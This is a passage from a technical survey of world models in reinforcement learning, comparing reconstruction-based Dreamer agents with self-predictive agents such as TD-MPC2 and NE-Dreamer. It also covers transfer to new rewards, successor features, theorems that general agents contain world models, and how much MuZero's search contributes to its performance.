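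Zhang and colleagues designed this environment to expose the fault and to promote their own model, which learns where in the image to apply reconstruction. Their model retained the shape and discarded most of the information about its position. This is an advantage only while position is irrelevant to the reward. If a later reward depended on it, DreamerV3's latent state would contain the needed information, while theirs would lack most of it.

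Unlike the probes, *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) measures return. With distracting backgrounds, Dreamer failed on every control task in the comparison. When the researchers used exact masks to limit reconstruction to the relevant parts of the image, returns came close to those of a Dreamer trained without distractions. Reconstructing the irrelevant parts was therefore a large part of the problem. But someone has to know in advance which parts are relevant, and choosing them for one task builds that task into the model.

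A defender of full reconstruction can reply that a bigger model has room for both the background and the ball, and that broad data make fewer details useless. DreamerV3's scores rose steadily as Hafner and colleagues increased its size from 12 million to 400 million weights, but they tested this on only two environments and added no distracting backgrounds to either.

Dreamer 4 better supports the part about data. Hafner and colleagues trained it on all the video but supplied actions for only 100 hours. On one of two measures of image quality, its predictions improved on those of a model trained without actions by as much as if it had been given all the actions. On the other, they achieved 85% of that improvement. In another test, the researchers withheld all actions from the Nether and the End, two regions of the game with their own landscapes and materials. The model still achieved 76%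 and 80% of the improvement there. Those landscapes helped the model predict what actions do outside the ordinary world, though an agent that never left that world would not need such detail.

Making the model larger has not entirely solved this problem. Dreamer 4's model sometimes blurs the items in the player's inventory or changes them over time. Crafting depends on these items, but pixel-based training may be neglecting their icons because they take up little of the screen, although Hafner and colleagues also point to the model's short memory, which covers only 9.6 seconds of play.

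## Agents that predict their own latent states

Dreamer's decoder makes the latent state account for every part of the image. An agent can do without the decoder and still learn something from each observation, by predicting how its own encoder will represent the next one. With an encoder φ and a latent model g, the self-predictive loss for one step is

L_self = ‖ g(φ(o), a) − φ(o′) ‖²

where o is the current observation, a the action and o′ the next observation. Dreamer's L_dyn term makes a similar comparison, but Dreamer's encoder also has to satisfy a decoder. Here the network produces both the prediction and the target, so training can lower the loss either by predicting better or by making the encodings easier to predict.

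### How a latent state collapses

The easiest encoding to predict is a constant. If φ maps every observation to the same vector, g only has to output that vector. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bridging State and History Representations* that the loss is then zero and the latent state contains no information.

Ordinary training moves toward this solution. Suppose each observation is a single number x with mean zero and variance 1, and the next one is 0.9x plus some noise that keeps the variance at 1. The encoder multiplies its input by w, and the model multiplies the encoding by m. The average loss is

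w²(m² − 1.8m + 1)

The best m is 0.9, which leaves a loss of 0.19w². The loss is 0.19 at w = 1 and 0.0019 at w = 0.1, so training can cut it a hundredfold by shrinking the encodings, without predicting x any better.

One remedy is to stop the gradient at the target, so that training treats φ(o′) as a fixed number. The slope of the loss with respect to w then becomes 2m(mw − 0.9w), which is zero when m = 0.9. Training therefore no longer pushes w toward zero, as long as the model stays close to its best fit. Ni and colleagues prove a version of this for linear encoders with many dimensions. If the model is always at its best fit, training preserves the inner products between the encoder's columns (one per latent dimension), so dimensions that start independent stay independent. The proof covers only linear networks trained without a reinforcement-learning loss, and it doesn't show that the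 preserved dimensions are useful.

A slow target network is a gentler version of the same remedy. The agent computes its targets with a second encoder whose weights are a running average of the first one's:

θ_target ← τ θ_target + (1 − τ) θ

With τ = 0.99, the target encoder moves 1% of the way toward the current encoder at each update.

A redundancy penalty works differently. For each pair of dimensions, it computes the correlation C_ij, over a batch of data, between dimension i of the prediction and dimension j of the target. The loss, known as Barlow Twins, is

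Σ_i (1 − C_ii)² + λ Σ_{i≠j} C_ij²

For a latent state with two dimensions, the loss is 0 if the model predicts both perfectly and they are unrelated. If both are constant, the loss is 2 because they correlate with nothing. If the second dimension is a copy of the first, the loss is 2λ.

Ni and colleagues tested the first two remedies by measuring the rank of the latent states, meaning the number of independent directions they occupy. On simulated robots, 50-dimensional encoders started with full rank. When gradients flowed through the target, rank and return both dropped, and stopping the gradient or using a slow target reduced the damage. They also ran 20 MiniGrid tasks, which are small grid worlds where the agent sees only nearby squares and earns a reward only on success. There, the slow target preserved the rank but the stopped gradient alone did not, a difference the theory doesn't predict.

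### What each kind of latent state has to keep

Ni and colleagues sort encoders by what their latent states retain of the agent's history, the observations and actions so far.

An encoder is sufficient for optimal values if it merges two histories only when every action has the same best possible return after both.

A representation of an agent's history is self-predictive if the current latent state and action determine the expected reward and the probability of each next latent state, so the rest of the history doesn't improve either prediction.

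A representation is observation-predictive if the current latent state and action determine the expected reward and the probability of each next observation. The agent must also be able to compute its next latent state from the current one, the action and the new observation.

Every observation-predictive encoder is self-predictive, and every self-predictive encoder is sufficient for optimal values. Neither implication holds in reverse.

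Suppose an agent is in one of two rooms and can only wait. Room A gives a reward of 0.9 immediately and ends the episode. Room B gives no reward now and a reward of 1 on the next step. With γ = 0.9, both rooms have a value of 0.9. Each room also has a lamp that alternates between on and off and does not affect reward.

| Encoder | Which room | Whether the lamp is on |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient for optimal values | May drop | May drop |
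| Self-predictive | Must keep | May drop |
| Observation-predictive | Must keep | Must keep |

The rooms have the same value but different immediate rewards, so a self-predictive encoder has to distinguish them. Only an encoder that predicts observations has to represent the lamp's setting. If the lamp switched at random, even that encoder could omit the setting, because it would not help predict the next one. Dreamer would still encode it, since it also reconstructs the current image.

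The information that a self-predictive latent state must contain depends on the reward. If every reward were zero, a constant latent state would satisfy the definition. Although the definition allows the latent state to omit the alternating lamp, training may not remove it, because the lamp is easy to predict and the loss has no term that removes it.

In *Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Kang and colleagues (2022) found that values computed from an agent's predicted latent states were consistently off, even though the agent had been trained to predict those states. Their method passes the predicted and real latent states through the same value function and trains the action values to match, which adds value equivalence to a self-predictive agent. They also kept the ordinary self-predictive loss, because the values are too inaccurate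 early in training to train the model well on their own.

Ni and colleagues also prove that a self-predictive agent doesn't need a separate reward predictor. If its latent state gives the correct optimal values Q and predicts the next latent state, the expected reward follows from

R(z,a) = Q(z,a) − γ E[ max Q(z′,a′) ]

This gives 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 for room A, where the episode ends, and 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 for room B. Such an agent's weights would still contain information about the reward even if the reward predictor were removed from its diagram.

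### One agent, three losses

Most comparisons between these approaches also change the planner, the network or the way the policy learns. Ni and colleagues avoided this by comparing three versions of a model-free agent that used no search and did not train on imagined trajectories. One version had an extra loss for predicting the next latent state, another had an extra loss for predicting the next observation, and the third had no extra loss.

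Adding self-prediction greatly improved the model-free agent on every standard robot task except the humanoid one. Ni and colleagues then appended between 16 and 256 random numbers to each observation. As the noise increased, agents that predicted observations got worse much faster than self-predictive ones. The agent with no extra loss did worst, although its training didn't require it to model the noise. On MiniGrid, observation prediction did best, followed by self-prediction and then no extra loss. MiniGrid observations consist of 147 noise-free numbers from a deterministic world, so almost everything in them is worth predicting.

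The MiniGrid experiments also compared training the encoder separately from the value function with training them jointly. The separate encoder learned only from rewards and predictions, while the joint one also learned from value errors. Joint training did at least as well with either kind of prediction, and much better with self-prediction. It would be easier to study the parts of a separately trained agent, but here that agent also learned more slowly.

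### TD-MPC2, a planner without a decoder

TD-MPC2 is a self-predictive agent for continuous control, where each action is a list of numbers such as joint torques. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, counts it among the strongest model-based agents for such tasks. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, built it from five networks:

z = h(s)  (encoder)

z′ = d(z,a)  (latent dynamics)

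r̂ = R(z,a)  (reward)

q̂ = Q(z,a)  (value of taking action a)

â = p(z)  (policy prior)

The first four train together on short stretches of recorded experience, with the loss

L = Σ_t λ^t [ ‖z′_t − sg(h(s′_t))‖² + CE(r̂_t, r_t) + CE(q̂_t, q_t) ]

Here s′_t is the observed next state, sg stops the gradient, and λ gives later steps less weight. CE is cross-entropy, an error measure for predictions sorted into bins. The value target q_t is the real reward plus the discounted value of the policy prior's next action, as estimated by a slowly updated copy of Q. Gradients from the reward and value errors update both the encoder and the latent dynamics.

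Hansen and colleagues also divide the latent vector into groups and apply a softmax to each, which makes the entries in each group positive and their sum 1. For example, a group with values 2 and 0 becomes roughly 0.88 and 0.12. They found this step essential for stable training. The softmax prevents the shrinking in the one-number example, though it would still allow a constant latent vector.

The policy prior learns to choose actions with high Q-values while staying somewhat random. As in Dreamer, its loss updates only the policy's weights, so the policy can't directly shape the latent state.

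To act, TD-MPC2 plans at decision time. It samples many sequences of H actions from a bell curve around its current plan and adds some sequences that the policy prior proposes. It runs each sequence through the latent dynamics and scores it by

Σ_{k=0}^{H−1} γ^k R(z_k, a_k) + γ^H Q(z_H, a_H)

Then it recenters the bell curve on a weighted average that favors the best sequences, and repeats. After a fixed number of rounds, it takes the first action of the plan and starts the next search from that plan shifted by one step.

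Suppose H = 2 and γ = 0.9. One sequence has predicted rewards of 3 and 3 and a final value of 4, so its score is 3 + 2.7 + 3.24 = 8.94. Another has predicted rewards of 1 and 0 and a final value of 10, so its score is 1 + 0 + 8.1 = 9.1. The planner chooses the second sequence, and almost nine tenths of its score comes from Q.

Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 simulated tasks with one set of hyperparameters. It did better than DreamerV3, the original TD-MPC and a strong model-free agent in each of the four groups of tasks. Most of the tasks supplied joint positions and similar measurements rather than images, so a decoder would have had no scenery to waste capacity on. TD-MPC2's advantage over DreamerV3 may come instead from its planner or its way of learning values. On ten tasks with images, the two agents performed about equally well.

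Hansen and colleagues also trained single agents on 80 tasks at once. The average score, out of 100, rose from 16.0 with 1 million weights to 70.6 with 317 million. All five of the agent's networks, including the latent dynamics, take as input a learned vector that identifies the task. The prediction of the next latent state can therefore depend directly on the task, unlike the prediction of the next frame in Dreamer 4. Some of that dependence is legitimate, because the tasks involve different bodies and objects, and the researchers found that the learned vectors reflected those more than the goals. But the design doesn't prevent the goal from influencing the predicted dynamics.

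### Procgen: when rewards alone teach too little

TD-MPC2 had the self-predictive loss from the start. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, added similar losses to MuZero, which makes their effect easier to isolate. They trained the agents on a limited number of levels from Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels, and tested them on unseen levels.

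One version of MuZero also predicted its own next latent states, and another reconstructed images. A third used a contrastive loss, which trains the model to pick out the encoding of the true future observation from a set of others. On the scale below, 0 is the lowest possible score in each game and 1 is the highest.

| Training levels | MuZero | With self-prediction | With contrastive loss | With reconstruction |
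|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Unlimited | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

The extra losses barely helped with 10 levels but helped a lot with 100 or more. The table doesn't establish which extra loss is best, because the rows for 10 and 100 levels come from a single training run per agent, and the runs with reconstruction at 500 levels ranged from 0.54 to 0.75.

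Plain MuZero scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on its own training levels in every row. When training data was limited, its low scores on new levels were therefore mostly a failure to generalize. But the extra losses must do more than improve generalization, because they still raised the score considerably with unlimited levels, where training and testing hardly differ.

Anand and colleagues call this result "somewhat surprising" because value equivalence can be taken to mean that a model should learn from rewards and values alone, in which case training it to predict more should waste capacity. They suggest that in complex, varied environments, even the task-relevant dynamics may be hard to learn from reward alone.

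Their result is consistent with the theorems of Grimm and colleagues, which describe what a trained model needs to get right but don't guarantee that it can learn those things from rewards with limited data. As in Tian and colleagues' linear control problem, a model learns more slowly from the reward, a single number per step, than from a whole observation, and in a video game the reward is often zero.

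Anand and colleagues trained a decoder on MuZero's latent states, without letting the decoder's training change those states, to find what information was missing. In the game Chaser, the latent state contained the precise current position of the player's character, but a prediction five steps ahead did not contain its position at that later step. The five-step prediction of an agent trained with reconstruction did. Since that position surely matters for reward, plain MuZero seems to have failed to learn something it needed.

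The scores do not fully fit this explanation. Chaser is the game used to illustrate how reconstruction improves pictures of the future, yet reconstruction left its test score at 0.24, the same as plain MuZero. Self-prediction and the contrastive loss both raised it to 0.89. In Dodgeball, however, self-prediction lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.41. In a separate set of robot-arm tasks, self-supervision did not reliably help when the reward function was new.

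### Three Dreamers without a decoder

Several 2026 papers remove Dreamer's decoder but keep its recurrent latent state and its training in imagination. They differ in what they replace the decoder with.

| Agent | What replaces the decoder | Hardest test | Compared with DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer-CDP | Prediction of the next image's encoding | Crafter, a simplified Minecraft | Score of 16.2% against 14.5% |
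| NE-Dreamer | Prediction of the next image's encoding by a transformer, with a redundancy penalty | Four memory and navigation tasks | Much higher returns on all four |
| R2-Dreamer | Matching the latent state to the current image's encoding, with a redundancy penalty | Five control tasks with tiny objects | Substantially higher returns |

*Dreamer-CDP* uses a stopped gradient and no slow target. It trains the predictor at a higher learning rate than the encoder to keep the predictor close to its best fit, which is the condition in the one-number example. It scores higher than DreamerV3 on Crafter, but the difference is within the variation between runs, and the DreamerV3 figure comes from earlier publications. The Crafter score gives more weight to rare achievements than to frequent ones. DreamerV3 had the higher total reward, 11.7 compared with 9.8.

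Dreamer-CDP's score fell to 3.2% without the new prediction loss, and to 6.3% without the losses that align Dreamer's predicted and encoded latent states. It was still 12.7% when reward errors could no longer change the latent state. As in the experiments with blocked gradients on DreamerV3, reward improved the latent state, but most of the useful information in it came from other training signals.

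In *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) tested NE-Dreamer on DMLab Rooms tasks, where an agent moves through a 3D space in first person and has to remember what it saw earlier. They compared agents with 12 million weights over 50 million steps and five runs, and NE-Dreamer clearly beat DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer. Performance collapsed when they removed the transformer, which reads the whole history of latent states. Nearly all of the gain also disappeared when they kept the transformer but had it match the current encoding instead of the next one, so predicting ahead mattered, at least in combination with the transformer. The main comparison doesn't include an agent that uses such a transformer to reconstruct the next image, so it can't show that predicting encodings is better than predicting pixels.

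Ni and colleagues had found the opposite order on MiniGrid, where agents also need memory. The most likely reason is that MiniGrid's observations are small and clean, while a 3D scene contains a lot of texture that a decoder has to reproduce.

*R2-Dreamer* predicts its own latent states only through the parts it inherits from Dreamer, since its new loss compares the latent state with the current image. Its strongest results come from versions of standard tasks in which the researchers shrank the important objects, such as a ball reduced to a twelfth of its normal size. Objects that small contribute little to a reconstruction loss. The researchers designed this test themselves, and they did not try moving backgrounds.

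### Different scores or different costs?

On ordinary control benchmarks, reconstruction and self-prediction now differ mostly in training time. R2-Dreamer was competitive with DreamerV3 on 20 standard control tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks, and NE-Dreamer matched DreamerV3 on the control tasks. In the same codebase, training R2-Dreamer for a million steps took 4.4 hours, compared with 7.0 hours with a decoder. The similar scores are limited evidence that the two approaches learn equally good latent states, because many agents already score close to the maximum on the control tasks.

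Results still differ when the observations are difficult. Agents without a decoder do better when there are tiny objects or random distractors, while agents that predict the observation can do better when observations are small and clean and rewards are rare. Agents trained on reward and value alone have done worse than both in most of these comparisons, and it isn't clear that more computing time would fix that. MuDreamer did well on Atari but reached only 7.3% on Crafter. The Dreamer-CDP paper suggests that the actions MuDreamer learns to predict may be too weak a signal there.

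Removing the decoder affects more than training time. Designers still have to choose some protection against collapse, and that choice can determine which details the latent state loses. DreamerPro, an older variant, prevents collapse by training on randomly shifted copies of each image. In the R2-Dreamer experiments, removing these shifts reduced DreamerPro's performance nearly to that of a Dreamer with no decoder and no replacement for it. Adding the shifts to R2-Dreamer made it worse on the tasks with tiny objects, where a shift of a few pixels can matter.

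## Giving a trained agent a new reward

The most direct test of whether an agent's model is separate from its goal is to keep the model, change the reward, and check whether the agent can pursue the new goal without relearning its environment.

### Exploring before there is a task

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, designed Plan2Explore, a variant of an early Dreamer, to pass this test. It learns its model without any task reward. During exploration, the policy instead earns a reward for reaching situations that the agent can't yet predict. Five small networks each predict the encoding of the next image, and the exploration reward is the variance of their predictions:

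D = Σ_k (μ_k − μ̄)² / (K − 1)

Here μ_k is the prediction of network k, μ̄ is the average prediction, and K is 5. Suppose the environment contains a coin that lands on 0 or 1. At first the networks' predictions differ, so the policy seeks out the coin. After enough tosses they all predict 0.5, the variance falls to zero, and the agent moves on. A reward for prediction error would keep the agent watching the coin forever, because no amount of data makes a toss predictable.

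After exploration ends, the researchers supply a reward function and use it to label every stored time step with a reward. A new reward predictor learns to predict these rewards from the latent states. Then a new policy and value function train on imagined trajectories, as in Dreamer. In the zero-shot test, the agent learns the task without further interaction with the environment. In the few-shot test, it also collects some episodes on the new task and adds them to its data.

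The agent therefore keeps its model and its recorded experience but must learn a policy and a value function from scratch. The comparison below includes an agent that explored with random actions and a Dreamer agent that received the task reward from the start.

| Average score | Plan2Explore | Random exploration | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, 20 tasks, 3.5 million steps | 564 | 342 | 695 |
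| Few-shot, 8 tasks, 1.15 million steps | 644 | 155 | 700 |

The tasks were simulated control problems that the agents saw only as images. Plan2Explore achieved 81% of Dreamer's average in the zero-shot test and 92% in the few-shot test, but most of the difference between the two tests comes from the choice of tasks. On the eight tasks that both tests share, the zero-shot agent averaged 637, or 91% of Dreamer's 702. The few-shot agent had explored for less than a third as long as the zero-shot agent, so its 150,000 steps of practice mostly made up for having less data.

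Sekar and colleagues write that Plan2Explore almost matches Dreamer, which is true of many tasks but not all. It scored higher than Dreamer at making a one-legged robot hop (433 to 337) but much lower at making a four-legged robot walk (183 to 921). The walking score may be low because an agent that seeks novelty collects few examples of steady walking, but the experiments don't establish the cause.

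The clearest result comes from an experiment that changed the half cheetah's reward. One Dreamer agent collected data only while learning to run forward. Sekar and colleagues then tested it on running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward, with no new data. It did about as well as an agent that had explored at random, even on running backward, and Plan2Explore did better on all three tasks.

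Both agents trained their models mainly by reconstruction, which doesn't favor one direction of running over the other. Dreamer most likely failed because its data contained few examples of the other movements, the same problem that Lambert and colleagues' cartpole models had. But reward errors also shaped Dreamer's latent state, and the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the limited data.

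### Fifty tasks for a robot arm

Anand and colleagues' Procgen tests changed the levels but kept the reward. They also tested MuZero on new rewards, using Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. They compared MuZero with a Q-learning agent, which was a copy of MuZero without the model and the search. Both agents trained on either 10 or 45 of the tasks and then attempted others with different reward functions, first without further training and then after 10 million frames of fine-tuning.

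| Success, percent | Q-learning | MuZero | MuZero with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 training tasks | 85.2 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| New tasks, no further training | 6.8 | 26.5 | 25.0 |
| New tasks, after fine-tuning | 80.1 | 94.1 | 97.5 |
| 45 training tasks | 55.9 | 77.2 | 74.9 |
| New tasks, no further training | 10.8 | 17.7 | 18.5 |
| New tasks, after fine-tuning | 78.1 | 76.7 | 81.7 |

MuZero transferred better than Q-learning before fine-tuning, but it still failed at roughly three quarters or more of its attempts. Adding reconstruction made almost no difference at this stage, although it had helped on new Procgen levels. After fine-tuning, the agents with reconstruction had the highest success rates, but reconstruction did not reduce total failures over the fine-tuning period. Pretrained agents learned the new tasks faster than agents that started from scratch, which Anand and colleagues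 call weak positive transfer.

This was a harder test than Plan2Explore's. Sekar and colleagues gave their agent the new reward function and retrained its policy in imagination, whereas MuZero was not given the function and had to learn the new reward by trial and error during fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, its search relied on the rewards and values it had learned to predict on the old tasks, so it could succeed only where a new task resembled an old one.

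The low scores therefore don't prove that MuZero's model predicted the arm's movements badly. Anand and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle may have been having to discover the reward. They also suspect the model because its data came from the training tasks, and errors in predicting rewards and values may have made the latent state over-represent whatever mattered for those tasks. They did not test these explanations separately. One could do so by freezing MuZero's model and training a new reward predictor, value function and policy on its latent states, as Plan2Explore does with its own model.

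When only the goal's location changed, both MuZero and Q-learning succeeded almost every time. These agents received measurements of the scene instead of images, which made the task easier. Still, the result shows that a model-free agent can handle a new goal if it is similar enough to the ones it trained on.

### Storing values as features and weights

Plan2Explore had to train a new value function for every task. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed splitting the value function itself, so that an agent can re-evaluate an old policy under a new reward with a single multiplication. They describe each move by a list of features φ and write the reward as a weighted sum of them:

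r = φ · w

The value of taking action a in state s and then following policy π is then

Q^π(s,a) = ψ^π(s,a) · w

where

ψ^π(s,a) = E[ φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + … ]

The vector ψ holds the successor features, which are the discounted amounts of each feature the agent can expect, and w gives the worth of each feature. Barreto and colleagues compare this to an animal whose desire for food and water changes with hunger and thirst, while what it will find along a given route stays the same.

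The column of three squares needs only two features. One is 1 when the agent leaves by the bottom exit and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same for the top exit. Suppose the agent has learned to walk down for a reward at the bottom. The designers then change the weights so that the bottom exit is worth 0.5 and the top exit 1. With γ = 0.9, the successor features for the middle square are:

| Policy after the first move | First move | Bottom exit | Top exit | Value under the new weights |
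|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always down | Down | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Always down | Up | 0.73 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Always up | Down | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Always up | Up | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If the agent has stored only the features for always walking down, it values going down at 0.45 and going up at 0.36, so it goes down. The best choice is to go up twice, which is worth 0.9. The new weights and the stored features are both correct, but the features describe an agent that turns round after one step up, so the top exit adds nothing to the value of either move.

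An agent that has also stored the features for always walking up can choose the highest value in the table and go up. Barreto and colleagues call this generalized policy improvement and prove that choosing the action with the highest value across the stored policies does at least as well as each of them. If the stored values can be wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε in this example.

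The guarantee depends on which policies the agent has stored. If none of them reaches a distant exit, the stored features give that exit a value of zero, however large its weight. The method also can't represent a reward for something outside the features, such as the lamps.

In *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017) tested an agent that keeps only one set of successor features. The agent walked to a goal on a 10 × 10 grid. When they moved the start and the goal by one cell, the old features helped it adapt quickly. They then moved the goal between the four corners, which changed the best route completely. The agent averaged 34.5 steps per episode, compared with 99.5 for a Q-learning agent.

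That success depended on making the agent act almost entirely at random after each change, which let it relearn its features. When it took a constant 30% of its actions at random, it learned to reach the first corner but failed to reach the goal within the 200-step limit after the goal moved to another corner. It succeeded again when a reward like the first one returned. Lehnert and colleagues conclude that successor features learned for one optimal policy can only serve as a starting point for learning another. They did not test Barreto and colleagues' approach to this problem, which is to keep a library of stored policies.

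Successor features separate the reward from the rest of the value function, but they leave the policy and the environment's transitions mixed together. A transition model represents the transitions separately from the policy, so a planner can use it to evaluate a policy the agent has never followed, provided the model is accurate for the states and actions that policy reaches.

### What success at many goals implies

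The more value functions a model has to match, the fewer ways it can be wrong, as in the example with s₁, s₂ and s₃. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about policies. If an agent succeeds at enough different goals, its policy must contain an accurate model of the environment, even if its designers never gave it one.

The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent sees the full state, has at least two actions, and can reach any state from any other. The agent's policy takes a goal and the history so far as input, and always chooses the same action for the same input.

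A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state eventually and another immediately afterward, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Anyone who can query the policy can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

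√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a transition with probability 0.5 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.01 at depth 5,001. For an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one, the error at depth 5,001 is still at most 0.032. But the bound is weak for rare events. For a transition with probability 0.001, it allows an error of 0.006 at depth 51 even if the agent is perfect. That is six times the probability itself, so the agent may contain almost no information about that transition.

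The proof describes how to extract the model by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a door opens on 30% of pushes, and the agent has to push it ten times. It can satisfy the goal in either of two ways:

- move left first, and then have the door open at most k times
- move right first, and then have the door open more than k times

The first move's only effect is to commit the agent to one of the bets. With k = 2, the door opens more than twice with probability 0.62, so a perfect agent moves right. With k = 3, it opens at most three times with probability 0.65, so the agent moves left. The switch at 3 gives an estimate of 3/10, which is rough because, with ten pushes, any probability between about 0.26 and 0.35 would produce the same switch. More pushes narrow the range but also make the goal deeper. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, but it can't often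 choose a bet that is almost certain to lose.

Richens and colleagues also prove that this method fails for agents that need to succeed only at goals for the next state. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If moving left reaches the goal with probability 0.6 and moving right with probability 0.3, the best choice is left, and it would still be left if the probabilities were 0.06 and 0.03. They construct a policy that is optimal for all such goals whatever the value of a given transition probability, so nobody could recover that probability from the agent's choices. Bets on repeated attempts avoid this problem because the agent's choice then depends on how a probability compares with a number that the experimenter can vary.

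Experiments tested the idea on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random behavior, and those with longer records could achieve deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. A simplified version of the extraction method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals an agent could achieve. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the extraction to work, at least in an environment this small.

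### Agents that act at random or can't see the state

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions. The agent may choose its actions at random, provided that δ is below one half. An agent that flips a coin between the two bets always has at least half the best possible chance of success, so a looser limit would include agents whose choices reveal nothing. For a fixed δ, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, though the bound is weaker than for deterministic agents.

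The result also holds when the agent can't see the full state, even if every state looks the same. The bets have no deadline, so after its first move the agent can wander at random until it has pushed the door ten times. It needs to know how often the door opens to choose the right bet, but it doesn't need to know its own location or find out whether it has won.

This depends on defining the goals in terms of the true state. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, all policies would do equally well and the agent wouldn't need to know any transition probabilities. Cifuentes also notes that rewarding speed might make the theorem false, because wandering at random would no longer be an optimal strategy.

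A further result requires the agent to succeed at fewer goals. Each of the original bets combines a huge number of sequences, while Cifuentes uses goals with only two. For example, the agent might choose between having a door open on one push and having it stay shut on several pushes in a row. If the door opens with probability 0.30 on each push, a perfect agent prefers three failures in a row (probability 0.34) to one opening, but prefers one opening to four failures in a row (0.24). From these two choices alone, we can infer that the probability of the door opening on one push is between 0.28 and 0.32.

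### How many goals are enough?

A narrow model can be enough for a single reward, but not for the goals in these theorems, which include bets on every transition in the environment. Training on many tasks doesn't necessarily rule out a narrow model. The 45 robot-arm tasks shared an arm and many of its movements, and none was designed to test a particular transition. The theorems also apply only to agents that succeed at the goals, so MuZero's failures on new tasks don't contradict them.

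Plan2Explore learned a fairly broad model without any task goals by collecting varied data and training on all of it. This model was an explicit component that the designers could connect to a new reward predictor. The agents in the theorem may have no such component. Richens and colleagues prove only that the policy determines the transition probabilities, and they state that this doesn't show whether the agent uses those probabilities to plan.

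The 20-state environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. An agent could choose its bets by planning with a stored model of them, or by looking up the best action in an enormous table indexed by goal and history. If both agents always made the same choices, the extraction method would recover the same 2,000 numbers from each. But a researcher who changed one transition in the planning agent's model would change its choices for every goal that depends on that transition. To change the other agent's choices in the same way, the researcher would have to edit every relevant entry in the table.

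The opposite error is also possible, since an agent with an accurate model may plan badly and fail at many goals. Richens and colleagues note that researchers might then find knowledge in the network's internal activity that they couldn't infer from its choices.

Researchers could give an extracted model to their own planner and use it to pursue any reward, whatever the original agent's internal structure. But to extract the model, they need an agent that accepts goals as input, so that they can offer it bets. An agent like the original MuZero, trained on one fixed reward, has no such input.

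## MuZero without its search

MuZero uses search both to choose moves and to produce training targets for its policy and value networks. If the networks learned those targets perfectly, the trained agent could play just as well without search. Turning off the search therefore shows how much of its benefit the networks have learned to provide.

### How a search trains its own replacement

AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 predecessor of AlphaZero, learned Go from self-play in this way. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes its search as a policy improvement operator because it takes the network's move probabilities and usually returns better ones. Training then makes the network output those probabilities directly, which is known as distillation of search. The value network learns from the results of games played with the search.

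Suppose the network gives the best move a probability of 0.2 and the search raises it to 0.3. After training, the network outputs 0.3 without searching, and a new search that starts from 0.3 may reach 0.5. Once a search no longer changes the probabilities in a position, there is no reason to search there. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) similarly argues that searches that use little compute and mostly repeat the network's first choice produce many training positions but little new information.

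Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero performed well in Atari with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network alone. They suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training. One might expect the network to do worse without search, because it does a fixed amount of computation for every position, including ones it has never seen, while a search does fresh computation for each.

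### Eight tasks and five variants

Hamrick and colleagues measured this on eight tasks. Three were video games: Ms. Pacman, Hero and Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pacman with randomly generated mazes. Two were strategic games, Go on a 9×9 board and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In the other three, the agent had to swing a double pendulum upright (Acrobot), make a cheetah run or make a humanoid stand.

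The variants of MuZero used the full search for some purposes and not others. Those that didn't use the full search to compute learning targets looked one step ahead in the model instead, and those that didn't use search to act sampled actions from the policy network. The scores below are scaled so that an untrained network scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100.

| Variant | Full search for learning targets | Search picks moves in training | Search picks moves at test time | Median score |
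|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | No | No | No | 46.7 |
| Learn | Yes | No | No | 68.5 |
| Data | No | Yes | No | 66.7 |
| Learn+Data | Yes | Yes | No | 90.3 |
| Full MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100 |

Search improved training by giving the policy better targets and by leading the agent into better situations to learn from. The better targets added 21.8 points to the One-Step score, and the better situations added 20.0. Together they added 43.6, about the sum of the two, and a statistical test showed no interaction between them.

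Learn+Data and full MuZero train in the same way, so the last 9.7 points come from searching at test time. The median hides large differences between tasks:

| Score, full MuZero = 100 | Learn+Data | Data | Learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 32.6 | 27.7 | −0.1 |
| 9×9 Go | 55.5 | 34.5 | 48.8 |
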